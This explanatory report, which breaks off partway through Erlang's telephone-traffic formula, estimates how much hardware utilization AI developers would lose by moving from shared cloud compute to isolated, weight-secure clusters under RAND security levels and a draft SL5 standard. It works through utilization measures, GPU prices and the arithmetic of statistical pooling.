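# Lost utilization when AI compute moves from shared cloud to dedicated secure clusters

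## What does it mean for an AI cluster to be well used?

An AI cluster is a large group of computers, joined by fast network links, on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. A company that develops these models can use a pooled cloud, where a provider owns the hardware and reassigns it among many tenants (customers, companies or teams) as their demand changes. It can also own or lease a dedicated cluster, which serves that company alone. An isolated cluster is a dedicated cluster with no outside network connection and with restrictions on moving machines and parts in or out. Developers consider isolation because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model.

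A dedicated secure cluster needs more machines than a shared cloud to do the same work. When one tenant of a shared cloud needs fewer machines at night, the provider can rent them to somebody else. On a dedicated cluster, the spare machines sit idle until the only tenant needs them again. How many more machines the dedicated cluster needs depends on how busy each kind of cluster stays, which is hard to compare because engineers measure "utilization" in at least five senses. The same cluster can score 95% in one sense and 35% in another.

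### Machines, jobs and three kinds of work

Accelerators are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. They are either graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from NVIDIA, or custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server, or node, is a computer that holds several accelerators. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000, both with eight GPUs per server. Users submit jobs, each made up of a program and a request for a certain number of accelerators, and software called a scheduler matches the jobs to free machines.

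To train a model, accelerators process an enormous quantity of text or other data and adjust the model's weights step by step. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026), small by the standards of the leading laboratories, took 5.7 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. A single H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, would need more than five years for that at a third of its top speed, which is a realistic pace. So engineers split a run across hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which exchange results after each step and cannot continue until the slowest has finished. The job can start only when all of them are free at once, an arrangement known as gang scheduling. If one machine drops out, the rest stop. Kokolis and colleagues write that a single failed component at Meta can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

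Research experiments are smaller runs in which staff test ideas, often before anyone commits a large run to them. They are numerous and hard to predict. Users of Meta's larger cluster submitted about 7,200 jobs a day. Across the two clusters, jobs on around 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the GPU resources. Most experiments can wait a few hours without much harm, although the researcher has to wait too.

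Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. Demand for live serving rises during the day and falls at night, and the work can't be put off until the next day because users are waiting for answers. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of the TPUs that Google uses for its own work, contrasts this with training, which has a steadier demand for computing. It also distinguishes bulk inference, in which a model works through a large batch of material with nobody waiting for each answer. Bulk inference can therefore run at night on hardware that live serving leaves idle.

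### Five measures

The simplest measure is the share of installed machines that work. Operators have to take broken servers out of service. Meta's clusters run automatic health checks every five minutes, and a server that fails one gets no new jobs until technicians fix it and it passes every check.

The next measure is the allocation rate, the share of a cluster's accelerator-hours that the scheduler has assigned to jobs. Google calls this occupancy. The 83% and 85% "cluster utilization" figures that Kokolis and colleagues give for Meta's two clusters appear to be allocation rates. The rate is easy to collect because the scheduler already keeps the records, but it is also easy to misread. If a job needs 1,000 chips and only 999 are working, it makes no progress, yet occupancy counts 999 chips as in use. Wongpanich and colleagues therefore prefer scheduling goodput, which counts only the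 time when every chip a job needs is up at once. Google's fleet exceeds 95% on this measure for jobs of every size.

A job that has been given all its machines may still not run, because it first has to fetch its software, start it and prepare the chips. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) examined about 40 million execution records from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that 52.7% never became ready to compute, although the machine had enough GPUs. This does not mean that half the fleet's time was wasted, because the figure counts records, not hours, and a job that failed within a minute weighs as much as one that held its GPUs for a month.

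Device activity is the share of time in which an assigned accelerator is computing. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded this every second for 31 days on 756 GPUs at a university. In jobs of two hours or longer, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time that the jobs held them. For 24% of the time, no program was loaded on the GPU, typically because the job was still downloading a model or preparing data. For the other 15%, a program was loaded but the GPU did almost nothing. Even the active time may include periods with very little arithmetic, because a GPU counted as active if any compute or memory signal reached 5%, or if data was flowing to or from it at a modest rate.

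Goodput is the share of running time that yields lasting progress. Training jobs save their state at intervals, in a file called a checkpoint, and after a failure they resume from the last one. Suppose that a run saves a checkpoint every hour and fails once a day. A failure then destroys half an hour of work on average, and if the restart takes another 20 minutes, the run loses 50 minutes out of 1,440. Its goodput is about 96.5%. During the half hour that the run later had to repeat, every machine was working, allocated and active, and none of the earlier measures registers the loss. (Usage varies. Kokolis and colleagues apply "goodput" to the productive output of a whole cluster. For a single run they use a related ratio that also counts the time a job spends waiting in the queue.)

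The last measure, model FLOP utilization or MFU, leaves the clock behind and counts arithmetic. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. The usual definition, as in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), is

MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / (peak operations per second)

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For training, the number of operations per token is roughly six times the number of parameters that the model activates for that token, the approximation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model with 100 billion active parameters thus needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 can perform at most 989 × 10^12 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so its ceiling would be some 1,650 tokens a second. If it gets through 577, its MFU is 35%.

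No cluster reaches its theoretical peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and heat and power limits keep their clocks below the speed the manufacturer used to calculate the peak. The arithmetic units also work on blocks of fixed size, so they pad the edges of a matrix with zeros and multiply those too. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a report from NVIDIA, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) write that engineers consider 35–50% utilization healthy for training, but that the company's own large clusters averaged about 20%. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google reached 72% on 1,024 TPUs with one very large language model, after its engineers found a way to overlap communication with computation.

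MFU figures also warrant some suspicion, since they depend on a manually entered formula. One NVIDIA training job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, but counters on the chips indicated 26%. The software's formula did not fit the model's design, so it overstated the arithmetic the model needed.

### 95% allocated, 35% MFU

Take a cluster of 1,000 accelerators. Thirty are under repair, which leaves 970 in working order. Another 20 stand free. The scheduler has given the remaining 950 to one large training run, so the allocation rate is 95%. The run loses 8% of its time to restarts and repeated work, for a goodput of 92%. While it runs smoothly, its MFU is 35%. Multiply these and the cluster delivers

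0.95 × 0.92 × 0.35 = 0.31

or 31% of the arithmetic that its chips could do on paper. Device activity does not enter the product, because it overlaps with both goodput and MFU; on this cluster it might well read above 90%.

These numbers are consistent and no cause for alarm. An MFU of 35% means that every machine spends part of each second on something other than the model's arithmetic, not that 65% of the machines are idle. Often a machine is waiting briefly for another machine's results, and a cloud provider could not rent such short gaps to another tenant. It could, however, rent out the 20 free accelerators right away.

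Wongpanich and colleagues break down the efficiency of Google's fleet in much the same way. Their overall measure is the product of scheduling goodput (the share of time a job has all its chips), runtime goodput (the share of that time that yields saved progress) and program goodput (how close the program comes to its ideal speed). They separate the factors because different engineers are responsible for each and have different remedies. The product is accurate only if the factors do not overlap, and it is often unclear from published figures whether they do. The *Beam* report is an exception. It gives an MFU of 21% for steady running and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart. Multiplying the 18% by a goodput that also included the warm-up would count the same loss twice.

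### What isolation changes

When a developer moves its work from a pooled cloud to an isolated site with the same chips and internal network, the allocation rate will fall because nobody outside the company can use the machines it leaves free. If replacement parts take longer to arrive, the share of machines in working order may also fall, and the site will need more spares on hand. Goodput can fall when a stopped job has to wait for a replacement server. All of these losses come from machines that are free, idle or held in reserve.

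MFU should hardly change, because it depends on the design of the model, the chips, the links between them and the quality of the software, and all of these move to the new site. The one plausible effect is a delay in improvements. Google's programs run closer to their ideal speed as engineers tune the software for a new chip, and an isolated site that admits software updates slowly would get such gains late. The delay would probably be modest, although none of these studies measured it.

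MFU is nearly constant, which makes the accounting much simpler. A cluster's useful output is the number of machines × allocation rate × goodput × MFU × peak speed. If two clusters do the same work, their outputs are equal, and any factor that is the same for both cancels. So if isolation doesn't change goodput or MFU, the relative number of machines the two clusters need depends only on their allocation rates, whether MFU is 20% or 50%.

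Comparing a cloud's allocation rate with a dedicated cluster's MFU is a common mistake. A single cluster could have an allocation rate of 95% and an MFU of 35%, as in the example above. Somebody who takes the 95% from a cloud and the 35% from a dedicated cluster will wrongly conclude that the dedicated cluster needs 171% more machines.

### The price of a useful hour

Let c be the cost of holding one machine for an hour, whether or not it does anything, and let U be the fraction of machine-hours that go to useful work. A useful hour then costs

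c / U

If the work takes W useful machine-hours every hour, the cluster needs W / U machines. Moving the work from a pooled cluster to a dedicated one therefore raises the number of machines by

U(pooled) / U(dedicated) − 1

For a fall from 80% to 60%, this gives 0.80 / 0.60 − 1 = 0.33, so losing a quarter of the original utilization requires 33% more machines. For the same 20-point drop, the increase depends on the starting level. A fall from 95% to 75% requires only 27% more machines, while a fall from 50% to 30% requires 67% more. A claim that isolation lowers utilization by 20 points is therefore incomplete without the starting level.

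Converting this into money requires an hourly price. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, the cloud provider's own price list, put on-demand rates in late November 2026 at $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for the newer B200. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged more for blocks of time reserved in advance. Its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an H100 at $5.19 an hour in US regions in August 2026. Long contracts are cheaper. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025.

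| Price of one accelerator-hour | Listed price | Useful hour at 80% | Useful hour at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $2.94 | $3.92 |
| H100, on demand, November 2026 (Nebius) | $4.50 | $5.63 | $7.50 |
| H100, reserved block in the US, August 2026 (AWS) | $5.19 | $6.49 | $8.65 |
| B200, on demand, November 2026 (Nebius) | $8.50 | $10.63 | $14.17 |

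A developer with enough work to keep 10,000 H100s usefully busy around the clock needs 12,500 of them at 80% utilization and about 16,667 at 60%. The roughly 4,170 extra H100s cost about $164 million a year at $4.50 an hour each, or about $86 million at $2.35.

The lower price is probably closer to what c is meant to represent. An on-demand price has to cover the hours when the provider's machines are unrented, so it already includes some of the idleness that the formula is meant to add, and a developer that takes over a whole site for years would not pay it. However, the contract price dates from March, when prices had risen by almost 40% in under six months. The dollar figures are accurate to within about a factor of two, and the 33% does not depend on them.

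### Why machines stand idle

The formula treats every idle hour alike. In practice a machine stands idle for one of three reasons, and they respond to isolation differently.

Headroom is working capacity that an operator leaves free to meet a rise in demand. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google deliberately leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. AWS also keeps some capacity free. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described its capacity as sold out for 2026 and largely sold out for 2027. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* quotes him as adding that "we always leave a certain amount for on demand". Buyers are queuing for every large block, so AWS could presumably commit that remainder too, but it holds it back because it wants customers who arrive without a reservation.

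Spares are machines that an operator keeps ready to replace ones that fail. Gang scheduling makes even a few of them valuable. If a training run on 4,000 GPUs loses an eight-GPU server and no replacement is free, the run must either stop or continue at a smaller scale. If it stops, the other 3,992 GPUs sit idle. A few spare servers can therefore be worth keeping even if they go unused for most of the year. The need for spares depends on how often hardware fails and how long repairs take, and has little to do with that week's demand.

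Fragmentation means that free chips exist but are too scattered for the waiting jobs to use. If a cluster has 100 servers of eight GPUs, and each server has seven in use, then 100 GPUs are free, an eighth of the cluster, but a job that needs a whole server cannot start. Large training jobs are affected most, because they may need thousands of chips in a particular physical arrangement, and free chips in other buildings don't help. Zhang and Liao, summarizing earlier work on Alibaba's clusters, list other kinds of unused GPUs: those on machines with no matching ordinary processors left, those in the wrong part of the network, and those that users have reserved but not used. A scheduler can fix some of this by moving or evicting jobs. Google's scheduler evicts medium-sized jobs before very large ones, which are slow to restart, or very small ones, which soon finish anyway. Evicted jobs lose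 any work done since their last checkpoint, so eviction can raise the allocation rate but loses some goodput.

Fragmentation is waste, and every operator would eliminate it if doing so had no downsides. Headroom and spares, however, shorten waits. On a cluster with every machine allocated, each new job has to queue until another one ends. Meta's research clusters run close to that condition. Kokolis and colleagues call them fully loaded, and any downtime there causes excessive queuing. When a cluster is used for serving, a queue means that users get slow answers or none.

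Utilization can therefore be low because of a sensible decision, or high while many people wait for machines. Suppose a cloud and a closed cluster both run at 80%, but the cloud's tenants start work within minutes while the cluster's researchers wait until the next day. Both have the same U, so by the formula neither needs more machines than the other, though most researchers would not call them equal. A fair comparison requires fixing the wait that tenants will accept for each kind of work, then counting the machines each arrangement needs to stay within it.

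## Which kinds of sharing would a secure cluster end, and which do AI developers use now?

The effect on utilization depends on which kinds of sharing the security rules forbid and how much the developer relies on each of them today. If a developer already keeps all its machines to itself, a rule against other tenants won't lower its utilization, but a rule that separates its own teams may lower it a good deal.

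### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. A developer at Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

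At the first two levels, the developer can keep its weights in an ordinary cloud provider's data centers. The rules begin to restrict sharing at Level 3, where a machine that stores weights may not also run less secure applications or serve another organization. The developer can still use a cloud if the network is dedicated to sensitive data, as in AWS's GovCloud. The rules at this level don't appear to stop the provider from erasing the machines and renting them to someone else when a contract ends, but dedicated machines can hardly switch customers from hour to hour.

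At Level 4, the weights have to be kept in a physically separate setup, which can range from one server to a data center. If a cloud provider hosts it, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could meet the requirements, although a more specialized one might.

Level 5 adds a network with no outside connection. RAND expects such a network to hold all of a developer's training and some or all of its research, and would allow at most 50 gigabytes of data to leave it each month. To serve customers, the developer would put the weights in sealed devices that can run the model but cannot release the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered Level 5 as a whole out of reach.

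The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper two. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were among the most controversial. So it is disputed whether a developer needs to give up all this sharing.

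### The draft standard for Level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns Level 5 into more specific requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants leading developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Current best practices fall short of that level, according to the project's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

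The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, and its authors expect to revise it substantially. It covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chip designs. It contains no figure for utilization, so any estimate of idle machines has to be inferred from the effects its rules would have.

Under the draft, protected work runs on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to any outside network. All of its hardware sits in Red Zones, which are hardened spaces with controlled entrances and shielding against radio leaks. Black Zones have no network path to the protected information but can be in the same building, so a developer could presumably run ordinary machines near the secure ones.

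Within the SL5 Network, the draft adds Weight Enclaves, which are separately isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights of "covered models". A covered model is one that the developer has designated as capable enough to need Level 5 protection. The developer trains, fine-tunes and runs covered models in an enclave, and also studies their inner workings there. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. Research experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the SL5 Network, where the rules on code are looser.

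A Weight Enclave therefore divides the secure site. A developer that follows the draft and also keeps some ordinary machines has at least three groups of hardware: the enclave, the rest of the SL5 Network and everything outside the network. If machines are idle in one group while jobs wait in another, the scheduler can't simply send the jobs to the idle machines.

| Kind of sharing | Rules that restrict it | What can continue |
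|---|---|---|
| With other companies | Dedicated machines at Level 3, a separate room at Level 4, no outside connection at Level 5 (RAND) | At Level 3, a provider can probably rent the machines out again after a contract ends |
| Between the developer's own sites | Each Weight Enclave stays in one facility and has no direct network link to another (Thiergart and colleagues) | Work that doesn't need protected weights can move over encrypted links |
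| Between protected and ordinary models | Ordinary models run outside the enclaves, and only signed code runs inside (Thiergart and colleagues) | Training and inference on protected models can share an enclave |
| Parts and technicians | Inspection of critical hardware before use, continuous escort of vendors (Thiergart and colleagues) | The developer's own cleared staff could look after several sites |

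### Other tenants and outside customers

Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe the risks of sharing equipment with other tenants in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), a July 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They write that operators schedule many tenants' work on the same equipment and may even divide a single accelerator among several tenants to raise utilization. A malicious tenant could break out of its own software environment and read a neighbor's memory. It could also mount a side-channel attack, inferring secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Even without an attack, a tenant with heavy traffic can slow down the others.

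Most of these dangers arise when two tenants use the same equipment at once, but Guo and Tomlinson describe one that arises when tenants use it in turn. If the operator doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may find some of the previous tenant's data there.

Large AI jobs take whole servers, so a rule against splitting a chip between two companies would barely reduce a big developer's utilization. Utilization would fall much more if the developer ruled out leftover data by never letting anyone else use its servers, because they would sit idle whenever the developer didn't need them.

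Guo and Tomlinson recommend less drastic measures, including closer monitoring, continuous identity checks and confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted and inaccessible to the operator while processing it. A pooled cloud could adopt all of these. They also describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which the users, the model's owner and the data center's operator each need protection from the other two. An isolated cluster removes much of this problem because one company can play all three roles, but that company then has to find enough work for the machines by itself.

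The draft SL5 standard cuts off customers as well as other tenants. The SL5 Network must not contain publicly accessible systems, so people on the internet could not use a protected model running there. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they have in mind a developer close to automating its own research. They argue that such a developer's models would be worth more for internal research than for sale.

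If an air gap separates the most important research from the machines that serve customers, that research can no longer use the ones that are free at night.

### Two sites that can't train together

Companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centers at once. A single site may not have enough electric power for the whole run, and combining sites also lets a company make better use of the spare capacity at each. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together in near real time.

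The draft would probably end training across facilities for protected models. A Weight Enclave may not span two facilities, and a hardware device limits how fast data can leave it, so that a thief could not copy the weights out in any useful time. Machines that train a model together exchange gradients, which are lists of corrections with one number for each parameter. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so a connection slow enough to prevent theft is also too slow for ordinary training.

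Thiergart and colleagues do not specify an exact limit, but RAND's figure is 50 gigabytes a month. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has two terabytes of gradients, so exchanging them once at that rate would take 40 months. Compressing the gradients a hundredfold would cut this to 12 days, but a normal training run exchanges them after every step.

The developer may carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which sites would exchange gradients this way once a day. They also list as an open question whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough against state attackers. If so, a later version might relax the rule.

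Inference is easier to share between sites. The developer can carry a copy of the weights to each enclave once, and after that only requests and answers need to cross the boundary. The draft allows this traffic between an enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network, so staff could send a request to whichever enclave has free machines, even though the enclaves have no direct link to each other.

The outbound limit could still restrict what the accelerators work on. Suppose an enclave has 1,000 accelerators for inference, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, and a token is about four bytes of text. Together they would produce four megabytes a second and use up a monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes in three and a half hours. For the rest of the month, they could work only on material that stays inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning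 from its answers, sending out summaries, or moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave. The last option also increases the amount of hardware needed inside the enclave and reduces the amount needed outside it.

An idle machine at one secure site can therefore help with another site's experiments and, to some extent, its inference, but not with its largest training runs on protected models.

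### Protected and ordinary models

On a shared cluster, when a large training run ends early, the scheduler can give its machines to the next job in the queue. A Weight Enclave has fewer jobs to choose from, because systems that don't need the protected weights, including less risky models, belong outside it. A researcher who wants to try an idea on a small model for an hour cannot use an idle enclave machine. Interactive coding is also forbidden there.

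The enclave can still share machines among its own jobs. If a training run stops, the same accelerators can serve internal requests to a protected model or use it to process a batch of documents, provided the developer has already signed the necessary code. The developer could keep a stock of signed jobs ready. The benefit depends on how much of the waiting work involves covered models. An enclave built for one training run has little other work to run when that run stops.

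Moving machines between the ordinary fleet and the enclave would be slow. Enclave accelerators need special security features, and their racks need shielding against electromagnetic leaks, so an ordinary server may not qualify. Before a machine left the enclave, the developer would have to make sure that no trace of the weights remained on it.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, and the answer could greatly affect utilization. If a separate rack is enough, the developer might resize an enclave one rack at a time as its needs change over the months. If each enclave needs its own building, the developer has to guess the right size before construction.

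The developer can still decide which models count as covered. A high threshold keeps the enclave small and saves machines by leaving most work on hardware that can be shared, but it also leaves more models with weaker protection.

### Parts and technicians

A cloud provider can keep one stock of spare parts for many customers and send its technicians wherever something breaks. Isolating a cluster interferes with both. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods that include X-ray imaging and electrical tests. A part from the provider's ordinary stock would have to pass such checks before it could replace a broken one.

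Parts don't leave freely either. At RAND's Level 5, several people must approve the removal of any hard drive from the isolated network, and removals should be rare. A developer would probably destroy many failed parts that another data center would return to the manufacturer.

The draft requires two people with the highest internal clearance to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone without that clearance, including a vendor's engineer, needs a continuous escort, which can delay repairs. RAND is even stricter and would never allow third parties access to the protected setup from Level 4 upwards. A developer that followed this literally would have to train its own staff to do repairs that the chip maker's engineers would otherwise do.

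### How developers hold their machines today

Developers get computing capacity in three main ways. They can use an entire site built for them or leased to them, reserve a fixed block of machines from a cloud provider for months or years, or take machines from the provider's shared fleet when they need them and return them afterwards.

Cloud customers share only the machines in the provider's common fleet. A developer with a long reservation pays for its machines whether it uses them or not, and the provider cannot rent the idle ones to anyone else unless the contract allows resale. The reserved machines are already a dedicated cluster, even if they stand in Amazon's building next to other customers' servers. We can therefore infer little about how much sharing a developer would lose from the fact that it uses the cloud.

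Developers with steady work have a financial reason to reserve machines. At SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price for an H100 and Nebius's on-demand price, reserving a machine is cheaper if the developer needs it for more than 52% of the year (2.35 / 4.50). This threshold is approximate because the two prices are eight months apart. A sensible developer would still reserve enough machines for its regular work and rent on demand only for peaks.

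The chip shortage also suggests that cloud providers move few machines between tenants from day to day. Amazon's chief executive said that customers have committed to most of AWS's machines a year in advance, and AWS can't move many of those between tenants. His statement covers all AWS customers, so it doesn't show what share the leading AI developers hold. But a company that suddenly needs 20,000 accelerators for a month can't count on finding them among the small remainder AWS keeps for on-demand use.

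Some of the largest companies do much of their work without outside capacity. Google pools its TPU fleet across its own teams and kinds of work, and Meta does the same with its two research clusters.

### Large runs, experiments and serving

The amount of sharing inside a company depends on its mix of work. A developer that used nearly all its compute for one training run would have little to share, since the run would occupy the machines for months. A developer with many experiments and a large serving business has far more chances to give idle machines other work.

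Developers seldom publish how they divide their machines among the three. Partial figures exist for Meta's research clusters, where jobs on around 4,000 GPUs used only 12% of the resources. But those clusters were much smaller than the sites companies now build for frontier models, and the figures don't include the machines that serve Meta's users, so they are weak evidence for how a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic divides its compute.

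The mix of work may also change by the time anyone builds an SL5 site. If Thiergart and colleagues are right that automated research will become more valuable than sales to customers, AI models that design and run experiments will make up a growing share of the work. Under their rules, the models would run in an enclave and the experiments mostly outside it. Both would need hardware at the same time, in changing proportions, but the developer could not move hardware between them.

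### What is left to lose

A ban on other tenants would change nothing for a developer whose own sites already serve nobody else, though isolation could still affect that developer in other ways. Meta's clusters reached allocation rates of 83% and 85% with only Meta's researchers using them, which suggests that a large company can keep a cluster busy without outside users.

However, Meta achieved those rates with many teams sharing a queue. The draft standard would split such a queue into at least two, and a rate from an undivided cluster can't show how busy the parts would be. The researchers at Meta and Google did not test the effect of dividing their fleets by level of secrecy.

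Some invented numbers show how the two losses might compare. A developer with 100,000 accelerators might rent 5,000 more from a cloud for one week in four. If it could no longer rent those 5,000 and bought them instead, they would sit idle for the other three weeks, an average of 3,750 idle accelerators over the four weeks.

Suppose also that the developer's customers use 40,000 of the original accelerators by day but only 20,000 for eight hours each night, when research jobs use the other 20,000. If all of that research moves behind the air gap, those 20,000 accelerators sit idle for a third of the day, which is equivalent to about 6,700 sitting idle all day. In this example, the loss of sharing within the company is almost twice the loss of rented capacity.

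The figure of 6,700 is close to a worst case. The developer would still have ordinary work outside the secure cluster, such as experiments on less capable models or bulk inference, and could run some of it at night. A higher rental peak, or customers spread evenly across time zones, could also reverse the comparison.

For a developer that already owns or reserves nearly all its machines, most of the sharing that isolation puts at risk is probably within the company. A smaller developer that rents much of its capacity by the hour would lose both internal sharing and access to the fleet it shares with other cloud customers, and would notice the loss of the shared fleet first.

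The loss also depends on how much of the work is protected. If only a few models are covered, the enclave is small and can't leave many machines idle. If nearly everything is covered, training, inference and research on those models can use each other's idle machines inside a large enclave, and little is left outside. The loss is probably largest when protected and ordinary work each need about half of the hardware and each half regularly has idle machines that the other could have used.

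## Why does pooling let fewer machines do the same work?

When several tenants share a cluster, one tenant's busy hour often falls in another's quiet hour, so their combined demand varies less, relative to its size, than any one tenant's demand. Engineers call this statistical multiplexing, and telephone companies relied on it for most of the twentieth century.

### Ten tenants

Let a tenant need μ servers on average, with a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far its demand typically strays from the average. If demand follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), a cluster of

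μ + zσ

servers is large enough except for a small share of the time. The factor z depends on how small that share has to be. For a 1% chance of shortage, or about seven hours a month, z is 2.33.

Now let n such tenants share one cluster. Their averages add up to nμ, but their standard deviations do not simply add, because some tenants will be below average while others are above. If the tenants are independent, so that one tenant's demand tells us nothing about another's, the variances add instead. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The total variance is nσ², its square root is σ√n, and the shared cluster needs

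nμ + zσ√n

servers. In separate clusters, the same tenants would need nμ + zσn. The first term is the same in both cases, so pooling doesn't reduce the machines that do the average work. It reduces the headroom, which grows with the square root of the number of tenants instead of the number itself.

Suppose ten tenants each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 30. With its own cluster, each tenant needs 100 + 2.33 × 30 = 170 servers, so the ten need about 1,700 and use 59% of them on average. In one shared pool, they need 1,000 + 2.33 × 30 × √10 = 1,221 servers and use 82%. Separate clusters therefore need 39% more servers for the same work.

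The pooled tenants also get slightly better service. If ten separate clusters are each short of machines 1% of the time, at least one tenant is short almost 10% of the time. The pool is short only 1% of the time, but the operator then needs a rule for which tenants get fewer machines.

The same square root appears in warehouse management. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, studied sellers who must choose their stock before they know the demand, and who lose money on both leftovers and shortages. If locations with identical, uncorrelated demands share one stock, these losses grow with the square root of the number of locations. Ten locations would together lose about 3.2 times as much as one location, rather than the ten times they would lose with separate stocks. Pooling works for spare machines too, since servers in different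 clusters mostly fail at different times.

### When demand rises together

Eppen also found that the saving depends on the correlation of demands. Correlation, written ρ, is 0 for independent tenants and 1 for tenants whose demand always rises and falls together. Each pair of tenants adds 2ρσ² to the total variance, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance becomes

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

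With ρ = 0.5, the ten tenants need 1,518 servers and use 66% of them, so more than half of the saving is gone. With ρ = 1, they need 1,700 again, and pooling saves nothing.

Adding more tenants shrinks the headroom per tenant toward zero only if their demand is independent. When demand is correlated, the headroom per tenant can't fall below zσ√ρ, which is 49 servers in this example. Pooling ten tenants already brings it down to 52, so adding a thousand more would save only three servers per tenant.

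Pooling saves more when tenants' demands are negatively correlated than when they are independent. Two tenants that each average 100 servers need 340 in total on separate clusters. If one is busy exactly when the other is quiet (ρ = −1), their combined demand stays constant and 200 servers are enough. Running research at night on machines that customers use by day comes fairly close to this.

### One tenant leaves

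When a developer moves to an isolated cluster, everyone else stays in the shared pool. The move therefore increases the total number of servers needed by the number the developer needs alone minus the number the pool can now do without.

In the independent example, the nine remaining tenants need 900 + 2.33 × 30 × 3 = 1,110 servers. The departure frees 111 servers, but the tenant that left needs 170 to do the same work, or 53% more. The total rises from 1,221 to 1,280, or about 5%, and nearly all of that increase comes from the tenant that left.

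The 53% applies to a tenant with a single, erratic demand. A large AI developer has many teams and products, and it already pools their demand. Suppose a developer has 100 workloads, each as variable as the single tenant above, and shares a cloud with nine other companies of the same size. Alone, it needs 10,000 + 2.33 × 30 × √100 = 10,699 servers, only 6% more than the 10,113 its departure frees in the cloud. Like the single tenant, the developer makes up a tenth of its pool, but combining its own workloads has already averaged out most of their variation.

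The benefit of pooling depends heavily on the workloads being independent. Teams in one company share deadlines and product launches, which can raise demand from many workloads at once. Even a weak correlation between workloads has a large effect when there are 100 of them.

| Tenant that leaves (a tenth of the pool) | Servers freed in the pool | Servers needed alone | Extra machines |
|---|---|---|---|
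| One workload, independent of all others | 111 | 170 | 53% |
| One workload, correlation of 0.5 with all others | 149 | 170 | 14% |
| 100 workloads, all independent | 10,113 | 10,699 | 6% |
| 100 workloads, correlation of 0.1 within each company only | 10,375 | 12,308 | 19% |
| 100 workloads, correlation of 0.1 across the whole pool | 12,210 | 12,308 | 1% |

The last two rows show that the source of the correlation matters as much as its size. If workloads rise together only within a company, the developer can't average out its own peaks but the cloud can, so the developer loses a lot of utilization by leaving. If all companies are busy at the same time, the cloud can't average out the peaks either. The developer still needs just as much headroom alone, but it loses almost nothing by leaving.

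The same arithmetic applies when a company divides its own servers. If the developer with 100 independent workloads puts half of them in a secure enclave and the rest outside, it needs 10,989 servers, about 3% more than with one cluster. That increase is small, but the estimate assumes that the developer knows in advance how much work belongs on each side and that the two halves are independent. If one half tends to be busy when the other is quiet, the increase is larger.

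### Erlang's formula

Assuming a normal distribution is convenient, but it leaves out how jobs arrive and finish. In 1917, the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published a formula for telephone exchanges that includes both. In his model, calls arrive at random, and each occupies a line until it ends. A call that arrives when every line is busy is lost.

The offered load A is the number of calls that arrive per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. It equals the number of lines that would be busy on average if there were always a free one. With k lines, the share of calls lost is

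E(k, A) = (A^k / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k / k!)

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The factorials get unwieldy for large groups, so engineers start from E(0, A) = 1 and add one line at a time:

E(k, A) = A × E(k − 1, A) / (k + A × E(k − 1, A))

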